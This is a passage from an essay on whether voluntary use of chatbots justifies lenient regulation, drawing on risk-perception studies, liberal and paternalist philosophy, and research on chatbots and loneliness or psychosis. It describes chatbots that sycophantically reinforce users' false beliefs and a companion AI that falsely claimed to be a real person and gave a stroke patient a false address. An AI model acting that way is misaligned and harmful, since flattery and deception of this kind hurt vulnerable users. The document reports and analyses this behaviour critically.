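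Contraceptives are probably the closest match to chatbots on the list, since people choose them without knowing their risks well, and any harm may come later. In 2013 their perceived risk was 17, tied for the lowest of all 30 items. This suggests that a chosen risk can seem mild even when people understand it poorly. But people may have thought contraceptives safe because regulators check medicines before they go on sale. If so, the low rating is a reason to keep those checks and does not support looser rules for a product that has not been through them.

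Ignorance can also lower perceived risk directly. In the 2013 study, people rated hazards with high unknown-risk scores as less risky, once dread was taken into account. A chatbot might therefore seem safe partly because its dangers are not yet familiar.

The surveys are poorly suited to measuring psychological harm. Participants who rated risk had to consider the chance of dying, and the severity question covered only whether a mishap would be fatal. On that scale, Irwin's 63 days in psychiatric hospitals would count as a mild outcome. The questionnaire would need another measure of severity to cover delusion or emotional dependence.

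Public reaction to a hazard depends on more than the number of deaths. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody immediately, and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths, but it did great damage to the nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues discuss formulas that estimate an accident's impact on society by raising the number of deaths to some power. With a power above 1, one accident that kills a hundred people counts for more than a hundred accidents that kill one each. But any such formula would put the impact of Three Mile Island close to zero. Slovic and colleagues suggest that the formulas leave out what people infer from an accident about future trouble. A single chatbot user's breakdown might cause wide alarm for the same reason, if people took it as a sign that the company did not understand its own product.

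People may also judge chatbots by what they resemble. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which Johnson and Tversky asked people how similar various hazards were. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its ratings on individual characteristics were very different from theirs. Johnson and Tversky suspected that these resemblances affect how people respond to new risks, and that nuclear power suffers from its association with nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine might therefore want different rules from someone who thinks of it as an unlicensed therapist, even if both regard using it as a free choice.

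In recent polling, Pew found that more adults think chatbots hurt lonely users than help them. This result does not show whether respondents thought those users had chosen the risk, how much safer they wanted chatbots to be, or whether they would accept weaker rules because use is voluntary.

A more direct test would change only whether people have a choice. Researchers could tell one group about an office worker who decides to use a chatbot and another about one whose employer requires it, keeping the benefit, the small chance of delusion and the warning the same. They could ask both groups how much safer the product would have to be before they would accept it. A large gap between the answers would be better evidence for leniency than anything in the 1978 or 2013 surveys, where choice almost always came with knowledge and control.

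## Whether accepted risk should set the rules

Even if that experiment showed that people tolerate more danger from a chatbot when the user has a choice, a regulator would still need a reason to write that tolerance into the rules. *Fallacies of risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists ten faulty arguments that are common in public debates on risk. One of them, the sheer size fallacy, resembles the step from acceptance to rules. As reproduced in a blog post also called *fallacies of risk* (Curry, 2013), the argument is roughly that people accept risk X, risk Y is smaller than X, and so people should accept Y. An example is the argument that the country should put up with injuries from chatbots because chatbots injure fewer people than skiing does. But skiers accept broken legs for the sake of skiing. Their tolerance does not carry over to a product that offers something else, or that its maker could make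 safer at little cost.

It also matters who runs the risk and who gains from it. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives the example of a person who earns a fortune by exposing either himself or somebody else to a danger. The two dangers may be equally large but not equally acceptable. The maker of a companion chatbot earns money from a risk that falls on the user, although the user gets something from the product too.

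The argument for leniency avoids the crudest form of this mistake because it compares hazards with similar benefits, one of which people chose. It therefore depends on whether choice justifies a weaker rule.

### What people mean by "involuntary"

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argued in a 1997 article, *A Note on "Voluntary" versus "Involuntary" Risks*, that the distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks is usually a proxy for other considerations. He thought regulators would do better to look at those considerations directly.

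He starts from the premise that voluntariness is a matter of degree, using flying and driving as one example. Most passengers choose to board a plane, while in many American cities it is hard to keep a job without a car. Yet people often think of the risk of a plane crash as imposed and the risk of a car crash as chosen. In the 2013 survey, participants rated the two as almost equally voluntary.

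People can also disagree widely about whether a single hazard is voluntary. Cross's *The Subtle Vices Behind Environmental Values* cites a study by Brian Baird of attitudes to air pollution from a metal smelter. The risk was considered involuntary by 92% of people who were averse to risk, but 64% of those more tolerant of risk considered it voluntary, presumably because residents had decided to live and work there.

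Sunstein's next premise is that people who call a risk involuntary often mean that those exposed would find the danger hard to learn about or hard to avoid, or that they get no benefit in return. In his example of workers exposed to carcinogens, one worker may not know that a chemical causes cancer. Another may know but have no other job available. A third may know, have other offers, and stay because the employer pays extra for the danger. All three are exposed to the same chemical, but only the third has chosen the risk in a way that might justify leaving it unregulated.

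These differences call for different remedies. A warning helps the worker who does not know about the danger, but not the one who cannot leave. Similarly, if chatbot users cannot find out how likely a delusion is, the company could study the problem and publish the results, but better information will not much help lonely users who have nobody else to talk to.

Sunstein also argues that the word can express approval of an activity's purpose, or blame for the victim. Few people want to spend public money on protecting skydivers, and the reason they would probably give is that skydivers choose to jump. But firefighters also choose their work and know its dangers, and hardly anybody thinks they should therefore have worse breathing equipment. The difference is that people admire firefighting and think of skydiving as a thrill. Someone who says that a user "chose" to confide in a chatbot may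 likewise mean that doing so was foolish. That judgment about the user doesn't help determine how safe the product should be.

Margolis goes further in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, published in the same journal in 1997. He suspects that people often decide how worried they are and then use voluntariness to explain it. For a generation, Americans wore seat belts on planes without complaint but resisted wearing them in cars, although car crashes killed more than 40,000 people a year. The usual explanation is that driving is voluntary, but Margolis replies that for most people driving is not really a choice, and that nobody chooses to meet a drunk driver or a badly designed road. If he is right, a regulator who asks the public whether chatbot use is voluntary may only learn whether the public is worried about chatbots.

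Margolis only sketches this argument, and a correlation between worry and perceived choice cannot show which comes first. Still, the argument weakens the case for any rule that depends on how voluntary an activity seems to the public.

### Choosing an activity and still wanting it safer

For regulating chatbots, the most important part of Sunstein's argument is his distinction between banning a chosen risk and reducing it. By choosing to jump, a skydiver shows that she prefers jumping, with its present dangers, to staying on the ground, but she may still want a more reliable parachute.

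Suppose a jump is worth $300 to her, costs $200, and carries a danger she would pay $50 to remove. She jumps because she comes out $50 ahead, so a ban would leave her $50 worse off. Now suppose a new device would reduce the danger to one she would pay $10 to remove.

| Rule | Price of jump | Remaining danger | Her net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $200 | $50 | $50 |
| Ban | none | none | $0 |
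| Device required, adding $5 | $205 | $10 | $85 |
| Device required, adding $60 | $260 | $10 | $30 |
| Device required, adding $120 | $320 | $10 | she stops jumping |

If the safety device costs $5, requiring it makes the skydiver better off, even though she was willing to jump without it. If it costs $60, she still jumps but would rather use the old equipment. At $120 she gives up skydiving, so the requirement has the same effect on her as a ban. So a safety rule differs from a ban only while people can still get most of what they wanted from the activity.

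Premise 2 of the argument for leniency, that regulation should follow what people accept, is much more plausible for bans than for improvements. The skydiver's decision to jump is evidence that a ban would take something from her, but it is very weak evidence against requiring a cheap safeguard, because nobody offered her a choice between jumping with it and jumping without it. Likewise, the fact that millions of people use chatbots for emotional support is a reason to hesitate before banning them, but it doesn't show that these people accept every way the chatbots might hurt them.

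The skydiver could buy the $5 device if a shop sold it, and a regulator might then leave the decision to her. Chatbot users are usually in a weaker position because they cannot buy a separate part that makes the model flatter them less. The company therefore decides how much safety comes with the product.

### Why a regulator might follow the public

Despite his doubts about choice, Sunstein still gives weight to the public's judgments. In *Experts, Economists, Democrats* (Sunstein, 1997), he criticises experts for overlooking features of citizens' judgments that are "far from irrational", and economists for relying on what individuals would pay to avoid a risk. He calls for a more democratic approach. An expert who counts only deaths misses other things people may care about, such as whether the victims agreed to the risk, whether it falls mainly on the poor, and whether it could affect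 future generations.

A person may also reasonably care about how a danger arises. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, illustrates this with groups of a thousand people facing different risks of death. Her example also works for harm from chatbots. Suppose that in one group of a thousand users, each has a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of a breakdown. In another group, there is a one-in-ten chance that a faulty update will expose everybody to a one-in-a-hundred chance of a breakdown, and otherwise there is no risk. The average number of breakdowns is one in both cases:

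- Separate risks: 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1
- Shared update: 1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1

A regulator who looks only at the average would treat the two groups alike. Linnerooth-Buyer argues that people may have good reason to prefer the separate risks, because each person then has more influence over their own fate. A user can choose to use a chatbot less often, but can't control whether the company's next update goes wrong.

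She also gives three reasons why inconsistent choices about risk should not disqualify citizens. Governments do not demand consistency from people buying toothpaste or cars. Experts have biases too. And people may care most about something other than the probability of death, in which case misjudging it matters less.

Sunstein and a group that included Paul Slovic, one of the researchers behind the 1978 survey, disagreed about how far a democracy should defer to such judgments. Sunstein had come to put more trust in expert cost-benefit analysis because he thought governments should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes. Kahan and Slovic (2006) replied in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that views about how society should work shape everyone's beliefs about danger, including those of experts. They argued that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing those beliefs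 as failures of reasoning. Yet in *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) suggest what may be the best defence of Sunstein's approach, which is that leaving the decision to experts could stop risk regulation from becoming a contest over whose way of life the law endorses.

Both sides face the problem that a single opinion can combine a value with a factual mistake. Someone who wants to ban companion chatbots may overestimate how often they cause delusions. He may also think it wrong to sell imitation affection to lonely people, a view that statistics about delusions would not change. A poll that records only his support for a ban cannot separate the mistake from the value. Regulators could give people the available evidence before polling them, but that works poorly where the evidence is limited.

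Even full deference to the public might justify only a modest difference in treatment. Cross cites a World Bank study by Maureen Cropper and Uma Subramanian in which people chose between programmes that save lives. Qualities other than the number of lives saved shifted their preferences by a factor of up to 2.5, which is well below Starr's factor of a thousand, and whether people had chosen the risk was only one of those qualities.

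### The liberal case for leaving chosen risks alone

A liberal can defend leniency by arguing that the state should respect adults' right to run their own lives, including the dangerous parts, even when most people disapprove. Cross is sceptical of voluntariness as a general standard but accepts that it rests on a legitimate right to control one's own body. Someone who chooses a risk can weigh it against her own plans and tastes, which she knows better than any regulator does. Doctors follow a similar principle when they let patients refuse recommended treatment.

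The liberal case also has a practical side. Inspectors and budgets are limited, and a person who can avoid a danger by giving up a hobby seems to have a weaker claim on those resources than a family living downwind of a factory. Restrictions also affect people who come to no harm. A rule that stopped chatbots from offering emotional support would take that support away from everyone who uses it, to protect those who might be hurt.

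Cross points out that people who take risks pass some of the cost to others through rescue services, medical care and disability payments. A long stay in a psychiatric hospital is expensive, and the patient seldom pays for all of it. This argument weakens the claim that a chosen risk is nobody else's business, but it would also justify restricting skiing, smoking and many other activities. A liberal could answer that the state should recover the costs through insurance or taxes without restricting the activity.

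The stronger limit on the liberal case is that it protects choices, and a poor safeguard is often something nobody chose. The liberal case doesn't give a company the right to sell a worse product than its customers want, but it does protect users against safeguards that get in their way. Americans once rejected seat-belt interlocks, which stopped a car from starting until the driver buckled up. The interlock didn't ban anyone from driving, but drivers had to deal with it every time they started the car. Many more people would accept a stronger seat belt than an interlock.

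### A critic of both dread and choice

Cross, a professor of business regulation at the University of Texas, thinks neither dread nor voluntariness is a compelling reason to base public health policy on public perception. He would start from scientific estimates of a hazard's harm and depart from them only if public demands were widespread and persistent.

He objects to relying on dread because it favours the familiar, and the majority decides what is familiar. Fear of new technology seems to him uncomfortably close to fear of immigrants and other outsiders. He also argues that policies built on the fears of comfortable people can shift danger onto poorer people. After public pressure over wildlife and general health, less persistent pesticides such as parathion replaced DDT, but they were more acutely poisonous to the farmworkers who handled them. He contrasts this with the removal of lead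 from petrol, which he says followed the science and helped the urban poor most.

Cross makes four objections to voluntariness. It is hard to define. It requires information that people rarely have about everyday risks. Drivers and new businesses could not get consent from everyone they might endanger. Voluntariness also encourages selfishness, because people demand protection from small risks when somebody else will pay for it. In Boulder, Colorado, residents wanted the city to bury overhead power lines that they feared might cause cancer. The city told them they could form a special district and pay for the work themselves. Cross uses the episode to argue that people find more risks acceptable once they have to pay for prevention.

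A similar bias could affect opinions about chatbots, since adults who do not use them would lose nothing directly from a ban on companion products.

Still, companies can share the selfishness that Cross describes in the public. A company that keeps the revenue while its users bear the harm has the same reason to call a risk acceptable. His preferred method also needs reliable estimates, and he draws most of his examples from hazards that scientists had studied for years. When a product is new and its harms are poorly counted, favouring the available numbers by default could lead regulators to assume that nothing is wrong. Wolff, in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, takes a position between the two camps. He accepts that such calculations can show where the same resources would prevent more harm, but he considers their current forms inadequate.

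Cross accepts that some risk-taking is clearly voluntary and relatively well informed, and that it calls for less regulation. But he objects to treating an activity as voluntary merely because it looks that way from the outside.

### Removing a companion or changing how it replies

Suppose many adults talk every evening to a companion chatbot that tends to agree with users when they say they want to die or have discovered a secret conspiracy. A regulator could order the company to withdraw the product, or it could allow sales to continue but require the chatbot to stop endorsing dangerous beliefs when users are in distress and help them reach another person. General-purpose chatbots already respond better than companion products to adolescents in crisis, so better replies seem technically possible.

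On Sunstein's reasoning, people's choice to use the companion is a reason not to withdraw it, but hardly a reason against improving its replies. People who signed up for company did not ask for encouragement in a crisis. He would still want to know the drawbacks of the change, and whether users can learn about the danger and avoid it. If they could not, and no redesign worked, his approach might even support withdrawal.

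A liberal would oppose withdrawal more firmly, at least for informed adults. A change in the replies would be easier to accept, depending on how it worked. A chatbot that answers a despairing user more carefully leaves her free to keep talking, but one that ends the conversation at the first mention of sadness is more like the seat-belt interlock, and a liberal might want adults to be able to turn that cutoff off. It is harder to say whether someone in the middle of a breakdown can make that decision freely.

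People who would give weight to lay values could support or oppose withdrawal. Some of the public's unease about chatbots for lonely people may reflect a sincere belief about what friendship should be. But users have values too, and a ban would signal to them that lawmakers consider their attachment worthless. Improving chatbots' replies would probably attract wider support, since people can favour it without taking a view on whether it is good to befriend a machine.

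Cross would ask for evidence on both measures. Before withdrawing the product, he would want to know how many users it harms and what they would do without it. Some might see more of their friends, while others might move to a less careful competitor or lose the only companionship they have. He would also be wary of a majority of non-users making that decision for a lonely minority. New replies could also have side effects, for instance if users learned to hide their distress so that the chatbot would keep talking normally. A trial could compare the harm under the old and new replies, which is much harder to do with a nationwide ban.

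So all four have more reason to support the change than the withdrawal, though Cross's support would depend on the trial's results. The advantage shrinks if the required change is too extensive, because altering a companion can itself distress attached users. A user who no longer recognises its personality may feel that the regulator has taken the companion away. A rule limited to how the chatbot handles distress would leave most of its other conversations unchanged.

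## What is known about psychological harm from chatbots

Cross would ask how many users a companion chatbot harms before withdrawing it. Someone deciding whether to use one might ask the same, since it is hard to accept a risk without some idea of its size. Researchers know a little about how chatbots affect loneliness and emotional dependence, but they do not yet know how often a chatbot causes a breakdown like Irwin's.

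### How many users show signs of trouble

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates the percentage of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress while using it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so the percentages represent large numbers of people.

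| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count them twice.

The estimates do not measure new cases. A man who has had manic episodes for twenty years is counted if he writes to ChatGPT during one. The estimates are also weekly, so they do not show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, to about 29 million, if a different 560,000 people did so each week.

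The estimates do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT either. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. A crisis helpline would find suicidal intent in a much larger share of its callers, but this would not show that helplines make people suicidal. To estimate how many cases ChatGPT causes, researchers would have to know how many of the same people would have become ill without it.

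The figures are rough even as a count of people showing signs. OpenAI's software has to find very rare conversations, and the company says it must tolerate some false alarms to catch enough of the real ones. Suppose that 300 users in every million really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software finds them all but also wrongly flags one in 2,500 of the others. That would add about 400 false alarms. The estimate would then be 700 in a million, or 0.07%, and more than half of the people counted would have been flagged by mistake.

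The software could also miss people. OpenAI treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania, and it began with the more severe conditions. A user who calmly believes he has discovered faster-than-light travel might therefore not appear in the 0.07%. OpenAI warns that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

A randomised trial is better at showing causes, because chance decides who gets which product. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, report a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly gave each person one of three versions:

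- ordinary ChatGPT, by text;
- a voice version with a neutral, professional manner;
- a voice version with a warmer and more expressive manner.

They also randomly assigned each participant one of three kinds of conversation. Some could discuss anything, some received a daily personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest received a daily impersonal topic, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Combined with the three versions, this made nine conditions. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

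In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported several differences between the conditions. For example, among people who spent the same time with the chatbot each day, those who talked to it ended up less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed. But comparing people at equal use partly undoes the random assignment. Participants with the warmer voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.4. Someone who typed for six minutes was therefore keener than most of the text group, while someone who talked for six minutes was typical of the voice group, so the two may have differed from the start. In a revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

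The clearest result is that, in every condition, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot finished the trial lonelier, more dependent and with less human company than lighter users. The researchers did not assign how long people used it, and although they allowed for how lonely each person was at the beginning, other explanations remain possible. A woman whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and finish the month lonelier, even if ChatGPT had no effect on her. Fang, quoted in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, is wary of people concluding that more use necessarily has bad consequences.

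| Result | Basis for the comparison | Possible explanation other than the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference between versions or topics | Random assignment | The trial may have been too short or too small to detect one |
| Heavier users did worse on all four measures | Participants' own choices | Troubled people may have used the chatbot more |
| Loneliness and human contact both fell slightly across the whole group | Before and after | Holidays, the season or other events |

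The last row is uncertain because everyone in the trial used a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial with a better comparison group. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

These trials are mildly reassuring about light use by ordinary adults. The average participant in the larger one spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, nobody averaged more than 28, and most had never used a companion chatbot. Irwin, by contrast, sent 1,460 messages in two days. The larger trial also had far too few participants to detect severe harm. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, fewer than one of its 981 participants would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, whatever the cause.

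### Studies of longer use

Several studies from 2026 followed people for longer or looked at heavier users, but the participants chose their own chatbots and how much to use them. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively, sought more companionship from them or shared more about themselves with them spent less time with other people in person. People who spent less time with others reported lower well-being, and this difference in time accounted for most of the link between chatbot use and well-being.

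The link between more intense chatbot use and lower well-being, by way of reduced in-person contact, was weak. The results are in standard deviations, a unit for how much people differ from one another. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity of use had about 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and each standard deviation less contact went with well-being about 0.15 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a loss of well-being of about 0.03 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in any one person. That average could still include a few people who had withdrawn almost completely.

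It is also unclear whether chatbot use or unhappiness came first, because Zhang and colleagues asked about recent chatbot use, human contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Unhappy people may have avoided company and turned to chatbots as a result. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the follow-up, and they may have been doing better or worse than those who did.

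Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, which let them examine whether chatbot use preceded loneliness or followed it. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they report that when people increased their social use of chatbots, they later felt more emotionally isolated, but this result came from a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

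The users who most need company may benefit least from chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research from the same laboratory as Zhang's study. It found lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions. This is also a correlation, and a person with few friends and a serious problem would probably have low well-being even without a chatbot.

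### Evidence that chatbots help

There is also experimental evidence of benefit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, examined user reviews of companion apps, which suggested that the apps make people less lonely. It then tested this directly and found that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Julian De Freitas, one of the researchers, told the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that chatbots aimed at elderly people or lonely young men would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

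Relief and harm can also occur together. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research that found both. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises a study in which users of AI companions said in interviews that the chatbots made them feel understood and let them practise social situations. But a statistical comparison in the same study found that several kinds of distressed language became more common among companion users.

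These findings conflict less than they seem to. Talking to a chatbot can make someone less lonely for an evening and still leave them with fewer friends after a year of regular use. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research in which the effect varied with people's age, their attachment style, and how they used the chatbot. The average effect may be close to zero because some people benefit while others are harmed. Researchers also measure different things, and Folk and Dunn got different results from the same participants depending on the questionnaire.

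The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI because the systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may be hurt in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues, for example, collected their data between September 2024 and May 2026. By the time such a study is finished, users may be talking to a chatbot that behaves quite differently.

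The evidence of benefit supports the liberal argument against restrictions because it suggests that a ban would deprive users of something valuable. It is much less informative about the risk of delusion, since a chatbot could relieve loneliness in most users and still contribute to psychosis in a few, just as a useful medicine can have a rare but dangerous side effect.

### How a chatbot and a user can reinforce a false belief

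The leading account of how a chatbot might contribute to a delusion is *Technological folie à deux*, by the psychiatrists and AI researchers Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025). *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. The researchers argue that the danger comes from the interaction between the chatbot's tendencies and the user's.

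The chatbot's tendency to agree comes partly from its training. Companies ask people to rate a model's replies and then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. People tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe, so the model can learn to support users' beliefs whether or not they are true. The loop then works like this:

1. A user writes that his colleagues may be plotting against him.
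2. The chatbot agrees that their behaviour sounds suspicious, in fluent and confident language.
3. The user takes the reply as an independent opinion and becomes surer of the plot.
4. His next message is more definite. Because the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, its next reply is likely to be more definite as well.

A friend might become worried, or might know the user's colleagues and disagree. Chatbots are more likely than a friend to back down when challenged, and a user who dislikes an answer can start a new conversation. Dohnány et al. add that users typically underestimate how much chatbots flatter them. If so, many people mistake a chatbot's repetition of their own views for a second opinion.

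A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the loop might hardly affect most people but overwhelm a few. Suppose the first agreeable reply raises a user's confidence in an idea by four points out of a hundred. If each later exchange adds half as much as the one before, the total rise levels off at eight points. If each adds a tenth more than the one before, the total passes 90 points after 13 exchanges. The rise is more likely to level off for a user who hears doubts from friends than for one who has stopped seeing them.

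Dohnány and colleagues tested part of the account by simulation, with one copy of an OpenAI model playing a user with some degree of paranoia and another playing the chatbot. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Over 300 simulations, paranoia in the simulated user increased paranoia in the chatbot's replies, which in turn increased the simulated user's paranoia. The result supports the claim that a chatbot can drift towards a user's fears, but it is weak evidence about people because no person took part and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia.

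*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, published in March 2026, analyses real conversations from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The study can show what such conversations look like but not how common they are, because the researchers found participants through advertisements, word of mouth and a support organisation, and left out logs that showed no evidence of delusion. Two of the psychiatrists who wrote *Technological folie à deux* also report seeing similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British clinics.

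The account is plausible and fits what Irwin's lawyers describe, but nobody has yet shown how often the loop starts in healthy people or how much it adds to illness that was already developing. Dohnány and colleagues expect the danger to be greater for people with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, and for people who are isolated or socially anxious. Knowing this would not have helped Irwin much, since he had no psychiatric history.

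### What users, companies and researchers do not know

Chatbot companies can see information that users lack, including how long people talk, how often the software flags a conversation, and how each new version performs in safety tests. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its latest model gave acceptable replies in 92% of difficult mental health conversations in one such test, compared with 27% for the August version. Users of the August version learned its score only when OpenAI announced the improvement.

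OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card Sensitive Conversations* says that the company built the test around cases its existing models handled poorly, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary conversations. The older version's score of 27% was therefore low partly because of how OpenAI chose the cases. Outsiders cannot work out from the two percentages alone how often the older version failed real people.

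Regulators, like users, have lacked public information about how companies deal with harm from chatbots. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test for harm before and after releasing a product, what they do to reduce it, and what they tell users and parents about it. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement and how they design and approve characters.

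The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies usually take about five years. In June 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that companies were cooperating, data was arriving, and he expected to publish a report in 2027. He hoped it would help legislators, whose debates have relied mainly on anecdotes and prominent cases. Meanwhile, more than 35 American states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots.

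The inquiry concentrates on children and teenagers, so it may reveal less about adults like Irwin. In February 2026 two US senators asked the FTC to look at older people too. Their *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026) describes a Mr Wongbandue, who had trouble concentrating after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly told him it was a real person and gave him a false address for a meeting.

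Companies could also find out things they may not know now. OpenAI's weekly estimates do not separate new cases from old ones, but a company could follow the same accounts over time and count how many show signs of mania for the first time, and after how much use. It could also release a safer version to a randomly chosen group of users first, to test whether it prevents harm. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a breakdown over a few months with the safer version and two in 10,000 with the old one. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A university would struggle to recruit that many people, but they would be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

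Such a trial would raise problems of privacy and consent, especially if researchers needed medical records to check who had become ill. Conversations alone are a poor substitute for those records, because a user who stops writing may have recovered or be in hospital. Still, companies could let independent researchers study long conversations with users' permission. *DelusionEval* (2026) points out that existing collections of ordinary chat logs do not capture the long exchanges and emotional dynamics of vulnerable users, which a test for delusion needs most.

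Other questions would remain open even if companies published everything they have. Nobody can confidently predict which healthy people will become deluded. The effects of using a companion chatbot for ten years, starting at fourteen, are also uncertain because these products have not existed in their present form for that long. In HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026), the researcher Talayeh Aledavood warns that the effects of such chatbots on people are still unknown.

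A good estimate of the average risk also would not establish whether a chatbot caused a particular person's breakdown. If a trial showed that a chatbot doubled the rate of breakdowns from one to two in 10,000, about half of the breakdowns among its users would have happened anyway, and the trial would not show whether Irwin's was one of them.

Companies could use warning labels to tell users what they already know about a chatbot's effects, but not about effects they have never measured. An honest label would state that the longest-term effects are unknown.

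## When a choice to run a risk counts as voluntary

A user who reads that a chatbot's long-term effects are unknown and keeps using it has made a choice, but she may not have voluntarily accepted those effects. Whether she has depends on what a voluntary choice requires, and the main philosophical accounts differ enough that the same decision can be voluntary under one but not another.

### Accounts of voluntary choice

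The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known example in *On Liberty* (1859). A man starts to cross a bridge that other people know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that an official could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". The man wants to reach the other side and wrongly believes the bridge will hold.

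But if the bridge might hold, Mill argued, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger, so the official may warn him but not stop him. Mill made an exception for a child, someone delirious, or someone in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents him from thinking properly.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out a fuller list of conditions in *Harm to Self* (1986). A perfectly voluntary choice would meet all of these:

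- The person is competent, which rules out infants and people with delusions.
- Nobody is threatening or manipulating her, and she is not choosing merely to escape something worse.
- She is not choosing out of ignorance or a mistake about the facts or the likely consequences.
- She is not in a temporarily distorting state, such as exhaustion, rage, depression, drunkenness or severe time pressure.

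Hardly any real choice meets all these conditions. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg therefore asked only whether a choice was "voluntary enough", and applied a stricter standard when the harm was larger or harder to reverse. For example, nobody needs to stop a tired man from putting the wrong jam on his toast, but if he is about to put arsenic on his eggs, a bystander should make sure he knows what it is.

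Feinberg's standard for voluntariness is also stricter when the harm is more likely. A glance at a warning might be enough if the chance of a breakdown is one in a million, but the user would need to understand a good deal more if it is one in a hundred. Nobody knows the figure for chatbots, so it is unclear exactly how much understanding to require.

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti looks instead at a person's alternatives. By her definition, which Bornschein quotes, a choice is non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because she believes her alternatives are unacceptable. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells Olsaretti's two main examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert and stays only because she would die on the way out. Nobody prevents her from leaving, but she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives behind a fence she cannot cross, but she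 likes her city and would stay anyway, so she stays voluntarily although she is not free to leave.

Olsaretti judges whether an alternative is acceptable by an objective standard, such as well-being, so a man who finds every drink except champagne unacceptable still chooses champagne voluntarily. Colburn adds that only serious harm to the chooser, or to people whose well-being she treats as her own, should make an alternative unacceptable. Otherwise, someone who jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby, because walking past would be unthinkable, would not be acting voluntarily. Olsaretti was not convinced by this restriction.

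These accounts lead to different conclusions about Irwin. He started paying for ChatGPT in March 2024 to help with his work, and he presumably had other acceptable ways to write code. His decision was voluntary by Olsaretti's definition. By Feinberg's, he voluntarily chose the subscription but not the risk of delusion, because he did not know there was one. The argument for leniency works only if the risk itself is voluntary, so Feinberg's account is the more useful test of it.

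### Soft and hard paternalism

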